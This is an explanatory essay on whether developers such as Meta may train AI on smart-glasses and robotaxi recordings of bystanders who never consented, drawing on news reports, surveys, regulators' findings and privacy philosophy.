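# Training AI on ambient recordings of people who never consented

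## Who gets recorded by other people's devices, and how do they enter training data?

Ambient capture means recording whatever happens near a sensor, without selecting who is recorded. Smart glasses do this when their wearer asks about something across the room, and driverless taxis do it on every street they drive along. Developers use some of these recordings to train artificial intelligence. They give the software, called a model, many images, clips or sounds, often labelled by hand, and adjust it until its answers match the labels. Most of the strangers in the recordings don't know this happens, and nobody has asked for their consent.

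A bystander, or third party, is someone recorded by a device or service they don't use, and who has no agreement with its provider. Bystanders differ from users and paid participants. A user bought the product, accepted its terms, probably without reading them, and has an account with settings. A paid participant signed a form and took money to make recordings, for example by wearing a camera while washing up because a robotics company wants the video. A bystander hasn't accepted terms, signed a form or been paid, and has no account, settings, or list of recordings to review and delete. The same person can have different roles, since the owner of one pair of smart glasses is a bystander to every other pair. A paid participant's flatmate who walks through the kitchen during a recording is also a bystander.

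Medical research has dealt for decades with the use of some people for the benefit of others, and two of its terms are useful here. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is an independent body that reviews research on people and can refuse to let it start. Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, understanding what they are permitting. By that definition, a user's click on "I agree" is weak consent at best. Bystanders haven't given even that, and in some situations nobody could get their consent. *Smart glasses*, a compendium that the French data protection authority (CNIL) assembled for the G7 privacy regulators, says consent from people in the background of a recording is "practically impossible" to obtain.

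### The devices

Of the devices that record bystanders, smart glasses are spreading the fastest. In *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*, Komando (2026) reports that Meta sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025 and expects Samsung's camera glasses, with Google's Gemini assistant built in, to reach American shops in mid-December 2026. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compiles market figures showing that global shipments of glasses without displays, which most people would take for ordinary eyewear, rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024. In the second half of 2025, shipments were 139% higher than in the same months of 2024. International Data Corporation expects annual shipments to roughly double between 2026 and 2030, and shipments of see-through glasses with displays to quadruple. These figures count devices, and the number of people who have been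 in front of one is unknown. The glasses also record only part of what they could see.

Other devices also record bystanders. Robotaxis need sensors pointing in every direction to drive, so they record pedestrians by design, and many privately owned cars now have outward-facing cameras too. A home robot's camera can capture guests, children and cleaners. Developers of housework robots also want first-person video of people doing chores, and a participant paid to film this may record a flatmate as well. Voice assistants pick up whoever is talking nearby. Amazon now processes Echo voice commands only in the cloud, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). A visitor's voice in the background can therefore be uploaded along with a command. When one person on a call turns on a meeting recorder, it transcribes everyone else too. Clinic scribes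 use the audio of a consultation to draft the doctor's notes, and a relative who came along may not have agreed to this even if the patient did.

Whether a company trains models on such recordings depends on the product and its settings. More is publicly known about Meta's glasses than about any other product, partly because some of the people who labelled the recordings talked to reporters.

### One picture, from the café to the model

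Suppose that a man wearing Meta's glasses in a café says "Hey Meta, translate this menu". A woman is eating at the next table.

The request makes the glasses take a picture. UploadVR gave this sort of request and a question about a plant as examples of what triggers a capture. It also pointed out that the glasses take a picture when they mishear another remark as "Hey Meta." With Live AI, a feature for continuous conversation, the capture can include video. This is the woman's only chance to notice something for herself, and on newer models she is unlikely to, because Meta has reserved the recording light mainly for photos and videos that the wearer wants to keep.

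The picture then goes to Meta's servers, where the assistant works out an answer. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026) explains that Meta stores the picture and that it doesn't appear in the wearer's camera roll. So the man, the only person in the café with any control over the picture, will not come across it among his photos that evening and think to delete it because a stranger is in it.

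The developer then selects which of the stored pictures to use. At this stage, software can discard pictures with people in them or blur the faces. No one has looked at the picture yet, so this is the last chance to remove the woman before a stranger sees her. Meta doesn't explain in its wearables policy how it selects pictures.

Contractors then label the picture by describing and categorising the objects in it, and some of them read transcripts to check whether the assistant answered the wearer's question correctly. A labeller may be the first person to look closely at the image and can notice the woman, but it is less clear what the labeller could do about her. Meta mentions no procedure in its public notices for removing a picture because a bystander is in it, and the labeller doesn't know who she is.

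The labeled picture becomes one of a great many examples in the training set. The developer can still delete it at this stage, if anyone can find it. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in response to each example. After that, deleting the file doesn't change the parameters. To be sure of removing the picture's influence, the developer would have to retrain the model without it.

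Nobody has told the woman about any of this, and it is hard to see how anybody could. Meta has no address for her, and to find one it would have to identify her from her face, which most people would mind more than the original picture. She won't ask for the picture because she doesn't know it exists. CNIL raises the same difficulty about the legal rights to see and erase one's data.

### Which requests and settings send footage to Meta

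Meta says it doesn't see everything the glasses record, contrary to a common belief. It treats saving a picture differently from asking the assistant about one. The table gives Meta's position as of autumn 2026, based on its policies and its statements to Engadget.

| What the wearer does | Where the recording goes | Does Meta train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo or video for the gallery | The glasses, then the wearer's phone | No, unless the wearer shares it with Meta AI or another service |
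| Turns on cloud storage for photos and videos | Meta's servers, for 30 days | No |
| Asks Meta AI about something in view, or uses Live AI | Meta's servers | It may, unless the wearer has turned off storage of visual data |
| Speaks to Meta AI | Meta's servers, as audio and transcript | Yes; wearers can delete recordings, but those in the US can't opt out of storage |

The exception in the third row is recent. Bell (2026) reported it on 24 September 2026 in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*. When the switch called "Store visual data from AI experiences" is off, Meta does not keep the pictures, show them to reviewers or train on them. The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026) reports that the switch does not affect anything Meta has already processed. It also does not cover voice recordings or metadata, such as the AI's text descriptions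 of images. Meta could therefore keep a description of the café, and perhaps of the woman in it, without keeping the picture.

Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) counts any background noise during an exchange as part of a "voice interaction." In a café, that includes other people's conversations. By default, Meta stores the audio for up to a year and uses it, with help from human reviewers, to improve its products. If the glasses were activated by mistake, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of detecting the error. Reviewers hear the voices at an altered pitch, which obscures the speakers' identities more than what they say.

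Only the wearer can use these controls, so a bystander's chance of staying out of the training data depends on whether a stranger has found a setting three menus deep in an app.

### What the labellers in Nairobi saw

The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into this labelling work on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026) names the reporters as Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom. They spoke to more than thirty employees of Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi that labelled data for Meta. Some, but not all, of these employees had worked on the glasses, teaching Meta's systems to interpret what the glasses capture.

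They described footage of people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one said, as quoted in Fortune (2026). Another thought that the people filmed on the toilet could not have known they were recording, because they wouldn't have done it knowingly.

That remark is about wearers, and most of the coverage also treated the affair as a scandal about users' privacy. But one of the workers' stories is about a woman who wasn't wearing the glasses. As A Learning Day's *The cost of the smarts behind smart glasses* (2026) reproduces it, a man puts his glasses on the bedside table and leaves the room, and his wife comes in and changes her clothes. She hadn't asked the assistant anything, but the video of her still reached a labeller in another country. The worker didn't explain which feature was running. It may have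 been a Live AI session that the man forgot to end, or a misheard wake word, and only the second would be a fault in the device.

Meta said that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, that many other companies do the same, and that it filters the data first. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that the filtering includes blurring faces, but that according to the investigation's sources the blurring sometimes fails. Interviews with workers are good evidence that it fails but poor evidence of how often. In the bedroom story, a working blur would have hidden only the wife's face.

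Accounts also differ on whether the wearers had chosen to share their footage. Fortune attributed it to users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder wrote that users couldn't turn off the assistant's processing. The Decoder's account fits better with later events, since Meta would hardly have needed to introduce an opt-out in September if sharing had been opt-in in February. The difference doesn't matter for the wife, because any choice would have been her husband's.

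Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees on 16 April. A class action over the glasses began in March, and the plaintiffs added a class of bystanders in September (Harrison Dupré, *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, 2026).

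### What Meta has promised the people in the frame

Meta's supplemental policy for its wearables, which took effect in October 2025, permits the company to use photos, videos and voice recordings from interactions with the assistant to improve its products, including the models behind the assistant (Meta, 2025). The wearables section uses "you" only for the wearer. Its closest reference to bystanders is the inclusion of background sound in voice interactions, and it makes no provision for them.

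The company has addressed bystanders directly elsewhere. In Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short paper from July of that year, it distinguishes two uses of the camera. One is taking a photo to keep, where the people in it "may want to know because the user may share it with others". The other is asking the assistant for help, for instance with a menu, where the wearer has no wish to save or share anything. Meta keeps the light for the first. For AI features that run with the light off, it promises steps such as "removing key identifiable information". (Practice may vary by feature: Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a question-and-answer sheet for shop staff, has the light staying on throughout a Live AI session.)

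This distinction has some merit, since a person in a restaurant may care more about appearing on somebody's Instagram account than in the corner of a picture of a menu. But the argument is based only on what the wearer intends to do with the image, and Meta saves the image even though the wearer doesn't intend to save it. Pictures taken for the assistant can be used in training, and on newer models the light generally stays off when the wearer takes them. The light blinks for gallery pictures, which stay out of training unless the wearer shares them. The paper does not mention training, and it leaves "key identifiable information" undefined, so a reader can't tell whether a tattoo, a voice or the inside of somebody's bedroom counts.

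A year later, Meta (2026) published answers to common questions about the glasses. It said that only the wearer can see their photos and videos, unless they choose to share them. That answer is about who can view the wearer's gallery, and none of the questions is about training AI on recordings of bystanders.

The sheet for shop staff goes a little further and makes users responsible for getting consent before they take a photo or video. It also names Meta as the data controller, the party responsible under European law for how personal data is used. Together, these statements leave the wearer to get consent for uses that Meta decides. Even a conscientious wearer would struggle to do this. He could ask the woman at the next table whether she minds being in a picture, but he couldn't tell her whether Meta will select it for training, who will look at it, or what the resulting model will do.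 Without that information, her agreement would not be informed consent to training. Cole (2026) reports in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* that in October 2026 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, sent Meta a letter asking which images it trains on and whether people can have data that the glasses captured of them deleted.

### Two cases

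Much of the argument below relies on two simplified cases. In both, the developer has no interest in who the recorded people are. In the robotaxi case, a company runs driverless cars in a city, keeps some of the street footage, labels the pedestrians in it and trains a system to detect them so the cars can avoid hitting them. In the glasses case, a company keeps images and sound from people's smart glasses and uses them to train a general-purpose assistant.

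The robotaxi company decides where its cars go and keeps them on public roads, while the glasses go wherever their wearers take them, including bedrooms. Detecting pedestrians is a specific purpose, and people crossing the road have an obvious interest in it working well. Nobody can list in advance what a general assistant will do, and most people recorded in the background of its training data will get no particular benefit from having been there.

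The robotaxi developer also needs the bystanders, because it can't teach a car to recognise pedestrians from empty streets. The glasses developer may need them for some tasks too. The assistant doesn't need the woman at the next table to translate a menu, but Meta promotes the glasses to people who are blind or have low vision, and a blind wearer who walks into that café may want to know whether somebody is sitting in the seat by the window.

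## Do bystanders notice the recording, mind it, and have a way to refuse?

The woman in the café can't object to a picture she doesn't know about. Her only cue is a small white light on the frame of the man's glasses. Several groups have studied whether people notice that light and know what it means.

### Whether people notice the light

*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports on a study by HateAid, a German organisation that is seeking a sales ban on one of Meta's smart glasses models. In the study, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the glasses' white light as a recording signal, and 65% couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Soares doesn't mention whether people saw the glasses in a photo, in a video or on somebody's face, which could change the results a good deal. The light can only warn bystanders who know what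 it means, and those who mistake the glasses for ordinary ones have no reason to look for it.

German authorities disagree about whether the recording light on smart glasses is visible. The Federal Network Agency, which enforces a ban on recording devices disguised as everyday objects, inspected several models at various distances and in different lighting. It concluded that a bystander up to five metres away could clearly tell that the wearer was recording. The agency has no current plans to publish its documentation, according to *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026). Hamburg's data protection authority reported on 10 September 2026 that the light was hard to see outdoors and in sunshine, and that generally only people close by who looked almost straight at the glasses could recognise it. The authority doesn't state which distances and angles it tested either, as *Datenschutzbehörde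 sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) points out.

Neither authority has therefore published measurements that anyone could check. The two verdicts may be compatible, since an official inspecting a light knows where to look for it, unlike a woman eating her lunch.

The light also varies with the model and the task. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), the Hamburg investigators saw the light on first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses flash for about a second for a photo, alternate between dim and bright during video, and glow dimly while the wearer used the assistant. On the second generation, it alternated between off and bright during video, which is easier to see, but it didn't come on at all when the wearer asked the assistant about the surroundings, in line with Meta's stated policy. In *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should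 Germany's Regulator Reconsider?*, Knake (2026) reports asking the Federal Network Agency about uses of the camera with the light off. The agency replied that it could not currently give an assessment.

Hamburg's investigators also blocked the light with certain stickers and paint without stopping the camera. TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* reports that newer firmware has fixed the problem. That helps against people who film strangers secretly, but not with the picture of the menu, which the newer glasses take with the light off. The woman's best clue in that case is hearing the man say "Hey Meta".

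Most people in one survey did not consider the recording light sufficient, even after it was explained to them. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in mainland China annotated photos of where the light is and how it works. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers considered it sufficient. They complained that the light is small and easy to overlook, disappears in bright surroundings, can be covered by wearers, and means nothing to people who don't know about it. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) had already judged lights and sounds ineffective in crowded public places in an early report on smart glasses.

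### What people mind

Most people say in surveys that they mind. In a French survey for CNIL (Biéri, 2026, *How do the French view smart glasses?*), 67% considered smart glasses a privacy risk, and 81% thought they were more likely to be filmed or photographed without consent by someone with glasses than by someone with a smartphone. Nearly nine in ten would find it disturbing to be filmed or photographed without being told. In Germany, 76% did not want others to record them with smart glasses, and 62% would not let a wearer into their home (Bitkom, 2026, *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister*). In Austria, 69% felt uneasy near a wearer, according to a press release by a group that wants the glasses banned (APA-OTS, 2026, *Umfrage zeigt*). Bitkom represents the digital industry, which has the opposite interest, so it is reassuring that the German and Austrian results are similar.

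Many people who dislike the idea of others wearing the glasses would like a pair themselves. In the German survey, 43% had used smart glasses or wanted to. In the French survey, 36% wanted to own a pair, and 78% thought the glasses could help people with disabilities.

Wang and colleagues asked both wearers and bystanders about the same six situations. On a seven-point scale, wearers rated recording as more reasonable than not in all six, from 5.9 on a street with travel companions to 4.2 in a gym among strangers. Bystanders were most concerned in the gym (5.5) and in a hospital (5.3). Overall, the two groups differed significantly on whether the wearer should ask first and how far the wearer should limit sharing of the recording. Wearers who knew the glasses better worried less, but bystanders were about equally worried however familiar they were with the technology, which counts against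 the idea that people will get used to being recorded. The sample was unusual, however, because the researchers recruited bystanders through university mailing lists and more than 80% of participants had a degree.

*The connected gaze* (2026), written by a digital sociologist, draws on interviews with users and non-users commissioned by the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities. It found that some people use smart glasses to monitor each other and gather evidence. It also found that people differ widely in how well they can use the glasses, which increases wearers' power over the people they record. Interviews like these can show what people do with a device but are a poor way to measure how often they do it. Both findings mostly concern what people do to each other rather than what the manufacturer does.

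The same is true of nearly all of this research. No study in the table reports asking people whether a company may train AI on recordings of them.

| Study | Who took part | Closest it came to AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, on HateAid | Adults; sample size not given | Whether people recognise the light and the glasses |
| Biéri, for CNIL | 2,128 French adults, online, January 2026 | 26% chose automatic transfer of data to the manufacturer as one of their two main worries |
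| Bitkom | 1,164 people in Germany aged 16 and over, by phone | Whether people want others to record them |
| APA-OTS | People in Austria aged 16 and over; sample size not given | Whether people feel uneasy near a wearer |
| Wang and colleagues | 293 bystanders and 232 wearers in China | What people want to know about "AI use", meaning recognition and analysis |
| EDPB | Users and non-users, interviewed | How wearers use recordings against other people |

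Respondents to the French survey could pick only two worries. 26% chose the manufacturer having the pictures and 57% chose image rights and consent, so some of the three-quarters who didn't choose the manufacturer may still mind it having the pictures.

PPC Land mentions a 2025 survey in which only 7% of German Meta users wanted the company to use their personal data to train AI. But they answered as account holders about their own data. Someone who would refuse to hand over years of posts might not mind appearing once in the background when a stranger records a menu, or might mind more because they got nothing from Meta in return.

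A person who doesn't want strangers to film her at all would presumably refuse training on the film too. It is much less clear that she would object to the training itself. She may worry about a clip on Instagram, but not about a car learning to recognise pedestrians from it. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that most people would say no in the glasses case, but weak evidence either way about the robotaxi case. A pollster could easily get better evidence by describing both cases and asking separately about the recording, the labelling by contractors and the training.

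### Asking the wearer, or the company

The obvious way to refuse is to ask the wearer to stop, which between 26% and 51% of the bystanders in the Chinese survey said they would do, depending on the situation. Between 31% and 39% would ask for the recording to be deleted. More of them, 52% to 80%, would avoid the camera. At a work meeting, 35% would put up with being recorded, compared with 10% to 15% in other situations, perhaps because it is harder to object to a colleague or a boss. These figures probably overstate how often people act in a real café, because respondents were imagining situations in which they already knew about the camera.

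Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that bystanders have to know they are being recorded, then approach the wearer and ask them to delete the recording. CNIL tries to shift this burden to wearers by advising them to inform people nearby and get their consent before using pictures of them. This advice works well enough when a considerate wearer takes a holiday photo.

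Asking the man to delete the picture of the menu works less well, because even if he agrees, he won't find it in his camera roll. Hamburg's investigators found that deleting the chat history in Meta's app left the same questions in a voice log elsewhere in the app, so he would have to clear both.

The woman could go to Meta instead. According to PPC Land, the company lets third parties object to training, but the procedure is considerably more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out and doesn't apply to data already collected. It is also very difficult to prove that a company has used somebody's data for training, Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares.

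### Banning the glasses from a place

Where smart glasses are banned, bystanders don't have to notice them and ask not to be recorded. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports that some schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues have begun to ban them. The hacker conference DEF CON reportedly made no exception even for prescription pairs, so attendees who needed them to see had to bring other glasses. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority urged venue owners to ban smart glasses through house rules. Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun* reports that Hamburg's parliament has backed banning the glasses on public transport and in swimming pools and saunas, partly because many people have no alternative to the bus.

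An effective ban prevents every use of a recording, including training, because no recording is made. But someone has to enforce it, which is hard for a waiter who can't tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Geofencing applies a ban technically, by making the glasses disable their own camera in certain places. Wang and colleagues asked ten researchers or designers and ten experienced wearers to rate twelve protective measures. Geofencing scored highest for protecting privacy, with 6.8 out of 7 from the first group and 6.0 from the wearers. One practical problem is that satellite positioning can't tell one floor of a building from another.

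No ban of this sort covers the street. A pedestrian who avoids glasses by choosing a restaurant that bans them still can't choose a street without robotaxis unless the city keeps them out.

### Apps, gestures and badges

Some people try to protect themselves. *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) mentions a joke about singing Disney songs, presumably so that copyright filters would catch the video. That might keep a clip off Instagram, but a picture taken for the assistant is never posted there.

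A detection app scans for the radio signals that smart glasses send out and alerts its user when a pair is close. But the signal doesn't show whether the camera is on, and in a full café it may not be obvious who is wearing the glasses. The glasses could instead broadcast their recording status to nearby phones. Participants in the Chinese interviews thought this would protect privacy better than a light or a sound, but they found it the least socially acceptable of those options. One wearer asked what use it would be to know about a recording without being able to stop it.

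Other measures let bystanders send a signal to the glasses. They could hold up an open palm, wear a printed code or an infrared marker, or carry a phone that broadcasts "do not record". The most elaborate version sends a request to the bystander's phone each time and waits for them to allow or deny it. Wearers rated this 5.8 out of 7 for privacy and 2.6 for convenience, and one remarked that a tourist site might mean negotiating with a hundred people. None of the wearers chose gestures for public places. Several participants objected on principle to making the recorded person do the work. All twenty participants were researchers, designers or wearers, and none took part as a bystander, so the ratings don't show whether bystanders would find these measures worth the trouble.

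Every such signal depends on manufacturers agreeing to honour it, and a device that ignores it works just as well. Most of these signals can also only mean "don't record me". A bystander might be glad to let a blind man's glasses describe her to him and still not want the picture in a training set. A signal that let her allow the first and refuse the second would restrict wearers less, and developers could apply it when selecting pictures for training, long after the glasses have described her.

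### Registries that need the person's face

A central registry might let a person opt out once, without having to wear anything. But developers would have to recognise her in order to leave her out, and how they would do that is a problem.

To exclude her, the developer needs a template of her face, which is a set of numbers that software computes from photographs of her. The software then has to find the faces in every picture, compute a template for each, and compare them all with the registry, so it analyses people who never signed up in order to find the few who did. Deleting the unmatched templates immediately would limit the damage, but the software would still have to compute them. A voice registry has the same problem, since the software would need a sample of her voice and would have to analyse every speaker in the café.

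The people most anxious to avoid recognition would therefore have to give companies they don't trust the means to recognise them. Anyone who stole the registry would have a list of those people. When Wang and colleagues asked about a similar system, which tells registered people when their faces appear in uploaded content, one researcher called the necessary database "extremely dangerous". The registry wouldn't be fully effective either. A strict match would miss a registered person in profile or behind a scarf, even though a friend would recognise her by her coat. Loosening the match would remove other people as well, which matters less for training.

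To honor a face registry, a robotaxi company that has no interest in who pedestrians are would, perversely, have to start identifying them so that it could leave some of them out. Hamburg's investigators found empty database tables in Meta's app with names such as "face_group", but no evidence of active facial recognition. A registry would give Meta a reason to turn facial recognition on.

A badge or a phone signal avoids this, because the software only has to recognise the signal. Another option is to assume that everyone has refused. The device blurs every face, keeps the originals encrypted, and restores a face only if that person agrees. Most survey respondents seem to want refusal as the default, and the woman stays blurred without doing anything.

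But before accepting a person's permission to restore her face, someone has to establish that the face is hers. If software does this by comparing faces, it needs templates again. Her phone and the glasses could exchange a code at the time of recording, which would work among friends but not when the wearer is a stranger she never notices. The encrypted originals are also still recordings of her, and their safety depends on who holds the keys. A developer that only wants training data could avoid this by never keeping the originals. Blurring on the glasses themselves would also use battery power, and one wearer in the interviews said that four ten-minute videos already drained the battery.

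### Privacy frictions

All these options except bans and default blurring leave the bystander to protect herself. In *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions*, law professor Takhshid (2024) argues for making manufacturers responsible instead. Regulators would require wearable AI devices that record sound or images to include "privacy frictions", which are tangible steps that alert a person to the device and give her a chance to object. If she doesn't object, the law would presume she consents.

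The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, wants signals of recording to be hard to ignore, and has suggested bright lights, sounds, smartphone notifications and distinctive designs. But conspicuous signals can put wearers off. One person interviewed in China found the idea of a loud voice announcing a video awkward, and another wouldn't buy glasses with a display on the front. Bystanders also disagree about which signal to use. In the Chinese survey, 72% of them supported adding a sound, while only 18% of the French respondents preferred one, though the Chinese respondents could choose several options.

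Takhshid accepts that friction makes a device less convenient and compares it to the cookie questions that slow down a website. The comparison is a little unfortunate because most people click those away without reading them. She criticises "I agree" boxes because people don't read or understand them and often have no real choice. A device's beep on a crowded bus has the same faults, and unlike a box, it doesn't even require a click. The beep also wouldn't tell anyone that the picture may train a model, so a bystander's silence could at most count as consent to the recording.

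Her proposal also covers fewer people than it appears to. She defines a "bystander" as someone the device interacts with or seeks information about, and explicitly excludes people who are there incidentally. The woman in the café would be entitled to notice if the man asked his glasses about her, but not if he asked about the menu and she happened to be in the picture, even though the picture can go into the same training set either way.

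Playing a sound at each use would burden disabled wearers most. A sighted tourist might use the assistant for a couple of menus a day, but a blind person may need it for every door, label and empty seat. The sound would draw attention to them all day and could mask the traffic and voices they rely on to get around. Hamburg's regulator saw some room for case-by-case exceptions for visually impaired wearers, partly because a cane or guide dog often makes them recognisable. But a cane doesn't show that its owner is wearing a camera, and an exemption would leave bystanders with no notice from some of the people who use the assistant most.

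The difficulty is smaller if the developer separates helping the wearer from training the model. A blind man who asks whether the seat by the window is free needs a picture for a few seconds. If the company deleted it after answering him, he would lose nothing, and the woman in the next seat would stay out of the training data even if she never heard a beep.

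## Is it wrong to train on a stranger's recording if no harm follows?

Suppose Meta keeps the picture of the menu and trains on it. The woman at the next table never finds out, no labeller recognises her, and the model never reproduces her face. Her life goes exactly as it would have without the picture. It isn't obvious that anyone has wronged her, and if no one has, the lack of consent doesn't matter.

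### What consent gives up

In moral philosophy, to consent is to give up a claim, or right, that one has against another person. A patient has a claim that a surgeon not cut her open, and a surgeon who does it without asking wrongs her in particular, even if the operation goes well. By consenting, she gives up that claim against this surgeon for this operation. O'Neil (2018) explains in *Consent in Clinical Research* that if researchers involve people only in ways that wouldn't wrong them even without their consent, those people have no claim to give up, so the researchers don't need their consent.

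Harming someone is different from wronging them. A new café can ruin the old one across the road without wronging its owner, who never had a right to the customers. People can also wrong somebody without harming them. O'Neil describes a study at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in which researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injection contained. The researchers argued that it posed no serious risk, but O'Neil writes that they still infringed the patients' right to decide what happens to their own bodies. However, epidemiologists routinely study medical records without consent, and few people object as long as the records stay confidential.

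The woman in the café seems closer to the patients in the records, since nobody touches her. But the hospital that supplies those records owes its patients confidentiality, while Meta has promised her very little.

### The case that bystanders have no claim

A developer can make a decent case that the woman recorded in the café has no claim to give up. She was in full view, and *No Privacy in Public = No Privacy for the Precarious* criticizes some legal doctrines under which the right to privacy in public is "nearly nonexistent". Training doesn't use up the picture or deprive her of anything, and nobody would notice the change that one picture among many millions makes to the model. People are also allowed to learn from watching strangers without owing them anything, as a teenager learning to drive does when watching pedestrians to get better at predicting their movements.

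The wife in the Nairobi workers' story was changing her clothes in her own bedroom, so her being in view can't be held against her. Training leaves the picture intact, unlike stealing a bicycle, which deprives the owner of it. But that doesn't settle much, because reading someone's diary can be wrong even though it leaves the diary intact.

Because each picture contributes so little, a developer loses almost nothing by leaving one out. In practice, developers adopt a policy that covers millions of people, and they have to justify that policy rather than each picture. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, separates small intrusions ("nicks") from large ones ("chops") and argues that privacy law lacks the vocabulary to tell harms apart by size, so that even the most robust privacy laws leave people more exposed to being watched. That is a good reason to regulate the policy, but a weaker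 reason to think that the woman herself has a serious complaint, because her own share of the intrusion is still small.

The comparison with the passer-by is harder to answer. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational responsibility, intellectual property, and AI training*, argues on behalf of artists that society may restrict AI training without restricting human learning, because human creators are responsible for how they use other people's work and an AI model can't be. This works less well for bystanders, because nobody holds the learner driver responsible for what he does with his memories of people crossing the road. More relevant differences between him and a robotaxi are that he forgets most of what he sees, that he can't send it to a contractor in another country, and that the pedestrians could see him too.

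Those differences concern the recording and who gets to look at it, and have little to do with training. This suggests that the developer's argument groups together several acts that need separate justification.

| Act | Robotaxi case | Glasses case |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The car films everyone near it, partly so as not to hit them | The glasses photograph the menu and the woman behind it |
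| Human viewing | A labeller marks the pedestrians in the footage | A labeller describes what is in the picture, which may show a café or a bedroom |
| Training | The footage slightly changes a pedestrian detector | The picture slightly changes a general assistant |
| Later inference | Someone uses the footage, or a model, to work out who was where or what sort of people they are | The assistant guesses something about a stranger in front of another wearer |

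A pedestrian can hardly object to being recorded if the car couldn't detect her otherwise. But that alone doesn't entitle the company to keep the footage for years, let contractors watch it, or search it for people like her.

### Two accounts of the right to privacy

In a 1975 essay, which Cambridge University Press republished online as *The right to privacy* (2009), Judith Jarvis Thomson remarked that nobody seems to have a very clear idea of what the right to privacy is. She argued that it is a cluster of other rights, mainly people's rights over their property and their own persons, rather than a separate right. One of these is a right not to be looked at. According to *Thomson on privacy*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, she thought that people waive this right when they walk in the street but keep it inside their houses.

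Thomson also separated rights over how others acquire information from rights over how they use it. She thought acquaintances don't violate your rights by gossiping about you if they learned everything they say without violating your rights or breaking a confidence.

This favours the developer in the robotaxi case. The pedestrian has waived her right not to be looked at, and labelling and training only use what the company acquired innocently. Even later inference would be permissible, however unpleasant, since it resembles clever gossip. The same goes for the woman in the café. The wife in the bedroom hasn't waived anything, so recording her and having a labeller look at the recording both violate her right. The gossip argument can't justify the training either, because it covers only innocently acquired information.

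The notes at Pomona College question the gossip argument on the grounds that Thomson could have appealed to a right not to be caused distress, but that right wouldn't help someone who never finds out. A better objection is that a woman who walks to work has to use the street, so it is a stretch to say she waives anything by being there. Even if she waives her claim against being glanced at, she doesn't necessarily waive a claim against being recorded and stored, just as a patient who agrees to one operation doesn't thereby agree to the next. A right not to be recorded could belong to Thomson's cluster of rights, but somebody would have to argue for it.

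The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor accepts that Thomson noticed something real but still thinks there is a general right to privacy. In his view, this right protects people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. Someone violates it by changing a person's surroundings, without adequate justification, in a way that greatly reduces this control.

On Marmor's account, the recording in the café is a problem even if nobody looks at the picture. People decide how to behave by checking who is around, and they can't do this properly in a room where any pair of glasses might be a camera. A robotaxi covered in sensors takes away less control, because pedestrians can see it coming and reveal little by crossing a road. If someone views the recording, the bystander has an audience they didn't know about, which matters a good deal in a bedroom but very little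 at a junction. Training is the hardest act to condemn on this account, because adjusting a model's parameters doesn't show the woman to anybody unless the model has memorised the picture and can reproduce it.

### When a flow of information breaks the norms of its setting

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that surveillance in public can violate a right to privacy, because information comes with the norms of the setting where people reveal it. In this theory, privacy means that information flows appropriately, so people can share a lot and still have privacy. The *Privacy* section of the textbook *Bit by Bit* gives the example of health records. Many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing them with another doctor but would mind the doctor selling them to a marketing company.

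Nissenbaum (2019) explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that a full description of an information flow specifies five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it passes. Consent is one possible condition, and others include confidentiality, purchase and legal duty. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change a condition because people can no longer see who sees them, even if anyone there could have seen the same thing. Similarly, a company that records and stores the contents of your trolley learns things that ten shoppers who each glance into it on different days do not.

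In the café, the woman eating and the other diners can see each other. When the man asks about his menu, a company and perhaps a labeller also receive her image. She can't see them, and the image lasts. Recording her and having a labeller look at the image therefore both depart from the norms of the café.

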